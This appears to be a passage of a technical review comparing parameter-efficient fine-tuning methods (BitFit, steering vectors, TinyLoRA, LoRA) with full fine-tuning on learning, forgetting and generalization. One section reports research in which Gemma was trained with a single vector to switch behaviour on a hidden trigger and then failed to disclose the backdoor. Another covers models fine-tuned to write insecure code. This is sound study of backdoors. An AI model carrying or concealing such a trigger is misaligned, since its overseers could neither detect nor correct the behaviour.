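The random subsets did worse on every task, which suggested that bias terms were special. Ploner and Akbik (2024) checked this in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* on four tasks with RoBERTa, this time searching for the best learning rate for each method on each task. A random subset needed a much higher rate than the bias terms, ten times higher on one task. With the rates tuned, the random subset did about as well as the bias terms, and full fine-tuning beat both on all four tasks.

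They also measured the gap between training and test scores, which Ben-Zaken and colleagues had called substantially smaller for BitFit without giving figures. To measure forgetting, Ploner and Akbik froze each fine-tuned network, trained a small new output module on RoBERTa's original task of filling in hidden words, and compared the score with the original network's. The last column of the table below shows the results.

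| What trains | Test score | Training score minus test score | Change in hidden-word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 94.3 | 4.0 | −5.8 |
| Rank-4 LoRA | 93.5 | 2.3 | −7.4 |
| Random subset | 93.0 | 2.5 | −6.8 |
| Bias terms | 92.7 | 0.7 | −12.0 |

Adding the first two columns gives training scores of about 98.3 for full fine-tuning and 93.4 for bias-only training. BitFit's gap is small because it fit the training data less well. Its test score was also slightly lower, so the small gap isn't evidence that it generalized better.

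Training only the biases also damaged the hidden-word scores about twice as much as training everything, which is surprising for such a small update. Ploner and Akbik think this is because a few parameters have to move further to achieve the same effect. The networks trained with BitFit still learned a second task almost as well as the others when all their parameters were trained on it, so the damage was not permanent. These results come from one small model, and larger ones may forget less.

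### One learned vector per layer, trained by reinforcement learning

BERT's tasks mostly require the model to produce a label. Sinii and colleagues tested whether steering vectors could make a model better at solving mathematics problems in several written steps, which looks more like a skill. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several solutions to each problem and training makes the higher-reward solutions more likely. A program gave a solution a reward of 1 if it contained the right answer inside a box, and 0 otherwise.

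Four models were trained on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, or on MATH, a harder set. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models trained and tested on MATH, averaged over eight attempts at each problem.

| Model | Before training | Steering vectors | Rank-4 LoRA | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
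| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training the vectors gave 88% of the improvement from training every parameter. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it beat full fine-tuning by 7 points, which Sinii and colleagues attribute to the regularizing effect of updating so few parameters. Full fine-tuning may also have needed different settings, since they tried only a narrow range. With Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA fell 3 points short of full fine-tuning, although they say it always closes whatever gap the vectors leave.

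Training on one dataset and testing on the other gives a small test of generalization, and training only the vectors had no consistent advantage on it. After training on GSM8K, the vectors scored higher than full fine-tuning on MATH for three of the four models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 22.8% with the vectors, as high as with vectors trained on MATH itself, and 16.9% with full fine-tuning. After training on MATH, full fine-tuning scored higher than the vectors on GSM8K for three of the four models.

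### Whether the skill was already there

Sinii and colleagues take their results as evidence that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens reasoning skills that a model already has. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that a steering vector can only amplify existing features. But the theorem about frozen random weights shows that constant offsets can in principle build new functions, so the conclusion needs other evidence to support it.

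One reason for caution is that the reward depends on format. A model that solves a problem but doesn't put its answer in a box scores zero. The scores of around 1% before training are probably due more to missing boxes than to weak mathematics, and some of the jump to 51% may come from learning where to write the answer.

In *Model Whisper*, Kang, Shi and Chen (2025) report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 50.6% on a 500-problem MATH test without further training. Sinii and colleagues got about the same score from that model only after training it, whichever parameters they trained. The two teams may have used different prompts and sampling settings, so the exact difference between their scores should not be relied on. Still, the model's score before this training can vary by nearly 20 points depending on how the questions are asked and marked.

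Kang and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence for a latent skill. They put 20 trainable vectors in front of the input, as in prompt tuning, and trained them on the test questions without the answers. They trained the vectors only to make the model more confident, by minimizing the entropy of its output, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 39.4% to 68.4%, close to the 70.4% that Sinii and colleagues reached by training all its parameters with correct answers. Since Kang and colleagues used no answers in training, the ability to find them must have come from the pretrained model. But the same method took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 50.6% to 49.4%. Either Llama had less unused skill, or making it more confident was the wrong way to bring that skill out.

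Even if the skill was already there, the success of the vectors doesn't show where in the network training acts on it. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a follow-up to this line of work, trained a single vector at one layer at a time and reports similar performance from many layers. By the time an early vector's effect reaches a later layer, it points in a direction nearly unrelated to the vector trained there, so the early vector isn't just producing the shift that the later one adds directly. A vector in the last layer also shifts the model's final vectors in a different direction than earlier ones do. The same score can therefore come from several internal changes. Vectors trained in one model also kept part of their effect when the researchers inserted them into a closely related model, which makes sense if both models inherited the same directions from pretraining.

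### Reinforcement learning with thirteen parameters

Sinii and colleagues trained 131,072 parameters in Llama-3.1-8B. At 16 bits each, they take up about 260 kilobytes, enough to store a short novel, so the vectors could contain a good deal of new mathematics. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank the update until it was no longer plausible that it held that much.

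Their method, TinyLoRA, starts by splitting each frozen weight matrix W into its principal input directions V, output directions U and strengths Σ, and keeps the two strongest. The update is

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The P's are small, fixed random matrices, so only the u numbers in v are trained. Many weight matrices can share the same v, and if they all do, the whole model has u trainable parameters. Training then adjusts a few numbers, each of which changes many weights in a fixed random pattern.

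With 13 such parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K, up from 76%, and with 120 it reached 95%. Here too the starting point is uncertain, because another table in the same paper, with baselines from a different team, gives the untrained model 88.2%. On that reckoning 13 parameters added less than 4 points, and full fine-tuning did no better. The harder tests leave more room for improvement. The average over six mathematics tests, after training on MATH problems, was:

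| Trained parameters | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 |

Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, as much as 26 characters of plain text. That is too little to hold a method for solving competition problems, so nearly everything the trained model uses must come from its pretrained weights. This argument is much stronger than the one from steering vectors because it doesn't depend on what a vector can amplify. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change, perhaps towards writing longer solutions.

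It is unclear what kind of "knowledge" this is. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they mention evidence that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, some of the hidden skill could be memory.

The training signal also mattered. Training the same 13 parameters on written solutions instead of rewards raised accuracy on GSM8K only to 83%. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. The paper's explanation is that a written solution contains many details, such as its wording, that the loss trains the model to reproduce whether or not they matter. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit per attempt, and all of it concerns success. By the same argument,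 a rater's yes-or-no verdicts should be easy to learn by training a tiny region, whichever of the two graders that training produces.

Such small updates do have one provable benefit. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive a guarantee from the number of bits C needed to write the update down. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and one samples many solutions per problem, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

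reward on new problems ≥ reward on training problems − √[(C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

where m is the number of training problems. For 208 bits, the 7,500 problems in GSM8K and δ = 0.05, the subtracted term is about 0.10, so accuracy on new problems can be at most about 10 points below accuracy on the training problems. A rank-1 LoRA on every matrix of an 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 3 million parameters. At 16 bits each, the term would be about 47, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1, and the guarantee would be worthless.

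To make the update small without losing much accuracy, Zhu and colleagues first trained an ordinary LoRA by reinforcement learning, then trained a TinyLoRA model to imitate it, and finally rounded the trained numbers. The resulting model kept 84–97% of the LoRA model's accuracy on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, and its guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of its measured accuracy. In mathematics, imitation also led to rewards about 10% higher than training the TinyLoRA parameters directly by reinforcement learning, so these few parameters could hold a better solution than reinforcement learning found when it trained only them.

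The guarantee covers new problems from the same source. For a different source, Zhu and colleagues require labeled examples from that source, and their bound then no longer contains C. The margin of error depends on the number of labeled examples, so a 26-byte update gets no better guarantee than full fine-tuning. A grader with 13 trained parameters would have a good guarantee of still agreeing with the rater on questions like those in training, but no guarantee about how it would grade convincing falsehoods.

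### LoRA updates that act like a single vector

In all these experiments the model did better at more or less the task it was trained on. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied a much wider kind of generalization, in which a fine-tuned model draws on what its training data imply to answer quite different questions. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on tasks like these:

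- The model sees distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities. The test is whether it can say which real city this is and answer factual questions about it.
- The model predicts the outputs of a Python function with a random six-letter name. The test is whether it can describe the function in words or code.
- The model always picks the risky option in made-up choices, or always the safe one, with nothing in the data to say which is which. The test is whether it describes itself as risk-seeking or cautious.

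A model could fit the first dataset either by connecting the codename to Tokyo or by learning each distance separately. Both solutions give the same answers in training, as the two graders do.

Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRA updates on the feed-forward parts of either all layers or one. On the city and function tasks, training all layers barely helped on the test questions. Training a single layer worked well on the function questions and reached noticeable accuracy on the city questions. On the risk task, the best single layer did as well as all layers together. They think training one layer probably avoids overfitting. This is some of the most direct evidence for restricting the trainable region, because the restriction seems to have changed which of two lessons the model learned.

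The choice of layer still mattered. The best was layer 2 for one function, layer 15 for Tokyo and layer 22 for risk, and late layers worked badly for the function. Wang and colleagues learned this by trying many layers and checking the test results. A developer who had to choose the layer in advance might have picked one that didn't generalize, and couldn't have detected the mistake from the training data.

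They then looked at what the single-layer updates do. For each token, they subtracted the layer's output without LoRA from its output with LoRA to get the vector that LoRA adds. They did this for 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all pairs of these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, meaning that they lay along nearly the same line, even though a rank-64 update can use 64 directions in that layer.

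To check that this direction was doing the work, they extracted it, removed the LoRA update and added the vector to the model directly. The model still generalized, though less well and less consistently than with LoRA. Vectors trained from scratch did better, matching or beating LoRA on all three tasks. (For the cities and functions, Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the tokens of the codename, so those vectors were not constant over the whole input.)

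They hypothesize that the pretrained model already represents concepts such as caution and uses these representations in many situations. Moving the activations towards "caution" makes the model both choose safe options and call itself cautious. Some of the evidence fits this well. When they compared the vector from the safe-choice model with the model's output vocabulary, many of the closest words meant "cautious" or "reduce", in several languages. The vectors for the cities and functions weren't readable in this way.

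In early layers, adding the difference between the model's activations on "London" and on "City 12345" works as a vector for the codename. One would expect training to find roughly this vector, but the trained vectors pointed in very different directions from it. Repeated training runs on the same function also gave vectors with little resemblance to one another. So training can reach many different solutions even when it is restricted to a single vector at a fixed place.

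If the hypothesis is right, a small region can generalize more broadly than a large one because it has little room to store particular cases and has to rely on something the model already uses elsewhere. For the grader, that could be a representation of truth or of what people find convincing. Either would carry over to new questions.

### How a constant vector can depend on the input

Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma to choose the risky option when a trigger appeared in the prompt and the safe option otherwise. They added a constant vector at the last token only. Although this vector was the same whether or not the trigger was present, the model made the right choice on nearly 100% of new examples of the same kind.

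They propose that the vector changes the last token's queries in later layers, which, as with query biases, moves its attention towards tokens with matching keys. Suppose the last token attends equally to ten tokens, including the trigger, so each gets a weight of 0.1. If the steering vector adds 5 to the trigger's attention score and nothing to the others, the trigger's weight becomes e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 0.94. If the trigger's value also points towards risk, the last token receives a strong push in that direction. In a prompt without the trigger, no key matches, so the weights don't change and there is no push. The vector is the same in both cases, so the conditional behaviour comes from the keys and values that the pretrained model already computes.

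They tested this by replacing the last token's queries in the steered model with those of the original model. Doing this in every layer stopped the trigger from working. They call this evidence preliminary, but it fits the explanation. In the same way, a grader trained with one vector could learn to give higher scores only to answers that contain a citation.

The same model failed the wider test of reporting that it had a backdoor, and did worse on those questions than the original model. Ordinary overfitting can't be the reason, since the model handled new examples of the trained task almost perfectly. Training with LoRA led to the same failure, so the result doesn't show that vectors are too limited for this kind of generalization. Even when only a single vector is trained, a model can do almost perfectly on held-out examples without generalizing any more broadly.

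### Broad generalization that stops at the edge of a domain

Other researchers soon repeated the experiment with different models and behaviors. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, fine-tuned models to make risky economic choices, to write insecure code, or to play a game in which the model tries to get someone to say a secret word. They then asked each model questions about itself, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The table shows the share of answers that correctly described the trained behavior.

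| What trains | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 LoRA on one matrix in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| One steering vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

For each behavior, the rank-1 result comes from the layer that did best. The small regions did worse only on the word game, the most complex task. Bozoukov and colleagues call the ability self-awareness, but the questions may not be enough to establish that. A vector that makes risk-related words more likely would lead a model both to choose the risky lottery and to answer "risk" when asked for its preference in one word.

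The vectors for different behaviors had almost nothing in common. In one model trained on both tasks separately, the vectors for risky choices and for insecure code were close to perpendicular. Adding the risk vector to the model in the insecure-code test led to self-descriptions that fitted the behavior in about 20% of answers, compared with more than 80% for the code vectors themselves. Each vector carried over from doing something to describing it, within one subject. If there is a general direction for "describe yourself accurately", training didn't find it. (Fine-tuning on insecure code can also have effects far beyond code, as the experiments with harmful data show.)

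### Averages that hide inputs steered the wrong way

A steering vector can have the intended effect on average and the opposite effect on many individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, examined 40 datasets, most of them about traits or opinions that a chat model might express. Each question had two answer options, one of which showed the trait. For each dataset, they computed a vector without gradient descent, by averaging the difference between the model's activations on the two options. They then added the vector at different strengths and measured how quickly the model's preference for the trait rose with strength, a slope they call steerability.

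Suppose the slope is 1.5 for half the questions and −0.5 for the other half. The average slope is 0.5, which looks like a modest success even though the vector makes the results worse on half the questions. Similarly, in many of the datasets, almost half of the inputs moved in the wrong direction.

Part of the reason was a spurious feature, the label on the answer option. Some vectors worked much better when the trait-showing option was labeled "A", others when it was "B", or when it was "Yes" rather than "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they made the vectors, so the bias came from how the model responds to steering, not from a pattern in the data.

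They also took vectors made with an ordinary prompt and used them with prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. The datasets where steering worked well under the original prompt were mostly the ones where it worked well under the new prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Vectors carried over less well when the model behaved differently under the two prompts without steering. This is a problem because people usually want a steering vector to make a model do something it doesn't normally do.

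Vectors trained by gradient descent may be more reliable, since training can penalize their errors. But it can do so only on inputs in the training data, and most of the successes in this section are averages over a test set. If a vector raised a grader's accuracy from 80% to 90% on a mixed set of answers, it could still have moved the scores of convincing falsehoods in the wrong direction.

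## Matched comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning

In a matched comparison, researchers train copies of one model on the same data, each with a different set of trainable parameters. They test every copy on the new task to measure learning, and on abilities the model already had to measure forgetting. The usual summary is that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning but also forgets less. Later work has shown that both claims depend heavily on how experimenters chose their settings, especially the learning rate.

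### Learning less and forgetting less

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on programming or mathematics. They used either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or instruction data. The instruction data contained about 73 million tokens of programming questions with answers and 103 million tokens of mathematical ones. They applied LoRA to every weight matrix at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and searched for the best learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning.

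GSM8K measured learning in mathematics, and HumanEval measured learning in programming. HumanEval has 164 problems, and a program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. The measure of forgetting was the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, on which guessing would score about a third. The table gives percentages. The LoRA scores are for rank 256, except the old-abilities score for programming instructions, which is for rank 64. The scores in a row don't always come from the same point in training.

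| Training data | New task, full | New task, LoRA | Old abilities, full | Old abilities, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, raw text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Programming, instructions | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

On raw text, LoRA learned much less than full fine-tuning, needing 20 billion tokens of code to reach roughly the score that full fine-tuning reached with 4 billion. On instruction data, LoRA with rank 256 matched full fine-tuning, but the lower ranks that developers more often use did not always match it. After four passes through the programming instructions, rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7%. LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning when trained on programming, but barely less when trained on mathematics.

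Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that a model that changes less will forget less, so they also asked whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning for the same amount of learning. They plotted each trained model's score on old abilities against its score on the new task. Longer training increases both learning and forgetting, so each method traces a curve. If one method's curve is higher, that method forgets less for the same amount of learning, and shorter training alone can't explain the difference.

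On programming instructions, rank-256 LoRA learned about as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. On mathematical instructions, full fine-tuning had the slightly better curve. On raw mathematical text, the curves overlapped at first, but full fine-tuning went on to reach much higher scores with no extra forgetting. Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA can offer the better trade-off between learning and forgetting for programming, and full fine-tuning for mathematics. They also found that LoRA limited forgetting more than full fine-tuning with weight decay or dropout, two standard ways to reduce overfitting.

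### Why one learning rate per method misleads

Each of those curves used a single learning rate, the one that was best for learning. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, argue that this choice accounts for the conclusion that LoRA forgets less. Their theoretical analysis shows why the choice matters. At the end of pretraining, the gradient of the pretraining loss is close to zero, so a small change ΔW to a weight matrix raises that loss only through second-order terms. The same change lowers the new task's loss at first order:

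learning ≈ −⟨ΔW, G⟩ and forgetting ∝ ½·E‖ΔW·x‖²

Here G is the gradient of the new task's loss, ⟨ΔW, G⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and E is an average over the inputs x that the layer receives on pretraining text. Halving ΔW halves learning but cuts forgetting to a quarter.

Suppose that, at the learning rates that are best for learning, full fine-tuning learns 10 units and forgets 4, while LoRA learns 8 and forgets 3. These invented numbers fit the description "learns less and forgets less". Suppose also that learning is proportional to the size of the update and forgetting to its square. If we shrink the full fine-tuning update to 80% of its size, it learns 8 units and forgets 0.64 × 4 = 2.56, so it matches LoRA on learning and forgets less. Lowering the learning rate has a similar effect, though not an identical one, because training also takes a different path. A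 comparison at one learning rate per method leaves out full fine-tuning at these lower rates.

Liu and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 small, a model with about 124 million parameters, and fine-tuned it with LoRA and with full fine-tuning on mathematics, general instructions or programming, over a range of learning rates. They saved the model at several points in each run. For each method, they then kept the Pareto frontier, meaning the saved models that no other model from that method beat on both learning and forgetting. For any LoRA model, there was a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Higher LoRA ranks generally gave better trade-offs than lower ones, the opposite of what we would expect if low rank itself protected old abilities.

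The result was the same with Llama-2-7B and the mathematical instructions that Biderman and colleagues had used. Keeping only the learning rate that was best for learning also reproduced the earlier finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less. The two sets of measurements are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is about which models to compare.

The result for the larger model is a limited challenge to the findings of Biderman and colleagues, because it concerns mathematics, where they had already found full fine-tuning preferable. Liu and colleagues used only GPT-2 small to retest programming, where LoRA had looked better. They say the main limitation of their work is that most of their models are small.

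Their conclusion also holds only if full fine-tuning uses the same optimizer as pretraining, or a closely related one. They pretrained one copy of GPT-2 with AdamW and another with Muon, a newer optimizer whose updates have nearly full rank. Each copy had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting when they fine-tuned it with the optimizer used to pretrain it. Plain gradient descent caused significantly more forgetting than either optimizer for the same amount of learning.

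Liu and colleagues propose an explanation based on the inputs x in the formula for forgetting. AdamW, like Adam, moves every weight by roughly the same amount. If that amount is 0.1, each output of the layer changes by at most 0.1 times the sum of the absolute values in x. The largest possible change is therefore 0.1 for x = (1, 0, 0, 0) and 0.2 for x = (½, ½, ½, ½), a vector of the same length. This means AdamW updates cause less forgetting when most entries of x are near zero, and Liu and colleagues found that networks pretrained with AdamW have sparser activations than those pretrained with Muon. With LoRA, the optimizer moves the entries of the two thin matrices by roughly equal amounts, but their product can change the entries of W by very different amounts. Under assumptions that idealize these observations, Liu and colleagues prove that matching the fine-tuning optimizer to the pretraining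 optimizer is close to optimal.

Other work also shows that low rank alone is weak protection against forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that ordinary LoRA training substantially reduced the model's old abilities. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model recovered about four percentage points. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting further, but the model learned less or took longer to learn. Lowering the learning rate in full fine-tuning can produce a similar trade-off.

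### When LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning

LoRA does not always learn less than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman, compares the two methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and a separate learning-rate search for every condition. On instruction and reasoning datasets of typical fine-tuning size, LoRA reached the same loss as full fine-tuning after the same number of steps. This required applying LoRA to all the layers' weight matrices, especially the feed-forward ones, and training enough parameters to hold the information in the data.

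Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. A fit to 14 Llama and Qwen models put the ratio at 9.8, which the lab has no adequate theory to explain. An experiment that uses the same learning rate for both methods will therefore use a poor one for at least one of them. A rate that suits full fine-tuning will make LoRA seem to learn less, and a rate that suits LoRA will probably make full fine-tuning seem to forget more.

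Thinking Machines Lab estimates how much capacity a dataset needs from two rough figures: a network can store about 2 bits per parameter after long training, and memorizing typical text takes at most about 1 bit per token. On Llama-2-7B, rank-256 LoRA on every matrix has about 640 million parameters, enough to store about 1.3 billion bits. Biderman and colleagues' raw-text experiment used 20 billion tokens of code, which could take up to about 20 billion bits to memorize, so it isn't surprising that LoRA fell behind.

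The same estimate doesn't explain why rank 16 fell behind on the programming instructions. At that rank, LoRA has about 40 million parameters, which can hold about 80 million bits, and the dataset has 73 million tokens. LoRA may learn more slowly than its capacity would allow. The studies also used different measures. Thinking Machines Lab compared losses, while Biderman and colleagues ran the generated programs, and a small difference in loss might correspond to a larger difference in the number of working programs.

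Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 LoRA, which has about ten times that many parameters, matched full fine-tuning. This is consistent with Morris and colleagues' experiments, in which far smaller updates also succeeded.

At every rank, LoRA's loss rose more than that of full fine-tuning when each training step averaged over a large batch of examples. Thinking Machines Lab suspects this is because a product of two matrices is harder to train than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so the difference may not matter much in practice.

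#### Attention and feed-forward matrices

Hu and colleagues recommended applying LoRA only to the attention matrices, and many later papers followed them. Thinking Machines Lab found that this learns more slowly than applying LoRA to the feed-forward matrices, even when the number of trained parameters is similar. In Llama-3.1-8B, rank-256 LoRA on the attention matrices has about 250 million parameters, and rank-128 LoRA on the feed-forward matrices has about 240 million. The feed-forward version reached a clearly lower loss, and adding LoRA to the attention matrices as well did not improve it further. The result also held for a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative feed-forward parts, and for reinforcement learning on mathematics.

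One possible reason is that the matrices with the most parameters usually contribute the most to the tangent kernel. In Llama-3.1-8B, about four fifths of each layer's weights are in the feed-forward part. Applying LoRA only to attention leaves out the feed-forward contribution, and raising the rank doesn't restore it. This explanation applies best to the early steps of training.

The lower loss shows only which placement learns faster. Thinking Machines Lab did not measure forgetting, and there is some reason to expect a trade-off between learning and forgetting here as well. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, removing the feed-forward updates improved models' performance on other tasks. So if attention-only LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning in an older comparison, the cause might have been the placement, the slower learning or the low rank.

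### Six PEFT methods compared with one another

If the learning rate can reverse a comparison with full fine-tuning, it can also affect comparisons between PEFT methods. Li and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for six of them: LoRA, DoRA, PiSSA, OFT, MiLoRA (which starts its thin matrices from the weakest components of the pretrained matrix) and HRA (which multiplies the matrix by a series of reflections). They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 examples of mathematics or programming, with three random seeds and five learning rates. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on 200 Wikipedia articles. They also taught an image generator to draw a particular cat and measured how much its other pictures changed.

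This made 12 settings: six in mathematics, two in programming and four with the cat. For each method, Li and colleagues used the learning rate with the best task performance on held-out data. LoRA had the lowest mean forgetting in 9 of the 12 settings, and no other method had the lowest in more than one. The results for Llama on programming, where the two accuracy columns are percentages of problems solved, are fairly typical:

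| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Rise in loss on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 31.7 | 50.8 | 0 |
| LoRA | 37.0 | 54.8 | 0.011 |
| DoRA | 37.8 | 56.1 | 0.014 |
| HRA | 35.6 | 55.6 | 0.015 |
| MiLoRA | 37.8 | 54.1 | 0.023 |
| OFT | 39.0 | 54.4 | 0.025 |
| PiSSA | 40.5 | 53.9 | 0.043 |

PiSSA caused about four times as much forgetting as LoRA. It did best on one programming test and worst on the other, so the extra forgetting didn't reliably come with extra learning.

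None of the six methods is full fine-tuning, so the study cannot show whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. It does suggest that plain LoRA is a good default for keeping old abilities if a developer has already decided to use a PEFT method. The count of 9 out of 12 also uses one learning rate per method, chosen for task performance, so it is open to Liu and colleagues' objection to the earlier comparison. Li and colleagues partly address this objection. When they held the learning rate and capacity fixed across methods, PiSSA still forgot the most in every complete language-model comparison. LoRA and DoRA also appeared repeatedly on the frontiers over all learning rates, while PiSSA never did.

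LoRA's one bad result in mathematics shows how strong the effect of the learning rate can be. These are the settings that Li and colleagues' selection rule picked for LoRA on Qwen:

| Rank | Chosen learning rate | Accuracy on GSM8K | Rise in loss on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.001 | 83.1 | 0.0237 |
| 14 | 0.00001 | 83.2 | 0.0020 |
| 28 | 0.00003 | 83.7 | 0.0038 |

The rank-7 model forgot about twelve times as much as the rank-14 model, with almost the same accuracy, probably because its learning rate was a hundred times higher. The selection rule used only accuracy, and several learning rates gave nearly equal accuracy, so small chance differences could determine which one was chosen and therefore how much the model forgot. A developer could avoid this by choosing the run that forgets least among those that learn the task about equally well.

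#### Whether preserving the weights' geometry preserves abilities

OFT and HRA are based on the idea that a model will keep its abilities if fine-tuning preserves certain geometric properties of its weights, such as their singular values. Li and colleagues found that LoRA also barely changes the singular values, and they derived why this is expected. An n × n matrix has n² entries but only n singular values. If a small update points in a random direction, on average only 1/n of its squared size goes into changing the singular values, so the change in them is about 1/√n the size of the update. For n = 4,096, that is 1.6%. The measured share in Llama was 3–4% for LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA, and about 11% for MiLoRA.

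Another such property is hyperspherical energy, which is high when many rows of a matrix point in similar directions. It changed by less than 0.01% on average under all six methods. At the largest capacity on Llama, PiSSA preserved it better than LoRA but caused more forgetting with every random seed. Loss rose by an average of 0.065 with PiSSA and 0.049 with LoRA. OFT and HRA showed no consistent advantage in the trade-off between task performance and forgetting. A developer therefore can't tell how much a model has forgotten from how little these properties have changed.

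#### What the published comparisons document

Li and colleagues audited the controls used in 64 papers on PEFT methods. Only nine papers documented repeated training, and only seven documented choosing learning rates separately. Only 13 reported which learning rates they had tried for both methods. In 25 papers, at least one main comparison matched the starting model, the data, the amount of training, the adapted matrices and the number of trained parameters, wherever this made sense. No comparison documented all the controls.

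These counts describe what papers report, and experimenters may have done more than they wrote down. For the choice of learning rates, the audit classed 53 papers as unclear and only four as clearly falling short. It relied on two AI-assisted readings of each paper, with disagreements checked against the originals. It covered methods in one software library, so its sample isn't representative of the field. Li and colleagues also cite a survey by Yu-Ang Lee and colleagues (2026), in which 46 of 64 studies reported a fixed learning rate. That survey found that LoRA and its variants reach similar peak performance once each has its own learning rate.

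### Different weights behind equal scores

Two models with equal scores can have reached them by quite different changes to their weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the weights by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components:

W = Σᵢ σᵢ·uᵢvᵢᵀ

Each component detects one input direction, vᵢ, and writes to one output direction, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The σᵢ are the singular values, and the directions are the singular vectors. Shuttleworth and colleagues call a singular vector y of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if it resembles none of the pretrained matrix's singular vectors xᵢ:

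maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where ε is a threshold that the researcher sets.

In high dimensions, a vector can be nearly orthogonal to every xᵢ, even though the xᵢ together span the whole space. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 diagonal matrix with distinct diagonal entries between 1 and 2 has the coordinate axes as its singular vectors. If u is the unit vector whose entries all equal 1/64, adding the rank-one update 10·uuᵀ makes a vector very close to u the strongest singular vector, with a singular value of about 11.5. Its cosine with each of the old singular vectors is only about 1/64. Full fine-tuning could make the same change, but LoRA has to put its whole update into a few rank-one components.

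Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for intruders among the ten strongest singular vectors of each matrix in RoBERTa models trained on six classification tasks and Llama models trained on programming, mathematics or chat. The models trained with LoRA contained many intruders, at ranks up to at least 256 in Llama-2-7B, while the fully fine-tuned models contained almost none. At rank 2,048, LoRA training on mathematics produced no intruders, and the weights looked much like those from full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues had earlier found that full fine-tuning makes changes with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA update, although it hardly alters the matrix's singular values.

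These differences in the weights also affected what the models forgot. In RoBERTa, the two methods reached the same accuracy on each task, but the fully fine-tuned models forgot more of the original task of predicting hidden words. How much the LoRA models forgot depended on the learning rate and on α, the constant that scales the update. Some settings gave nearly identical task accuracy but made the LoRA models forget more than the fully fine-tuned ones. For each choice of learning rate and α, the models that forgot the least had the fewest intruders.

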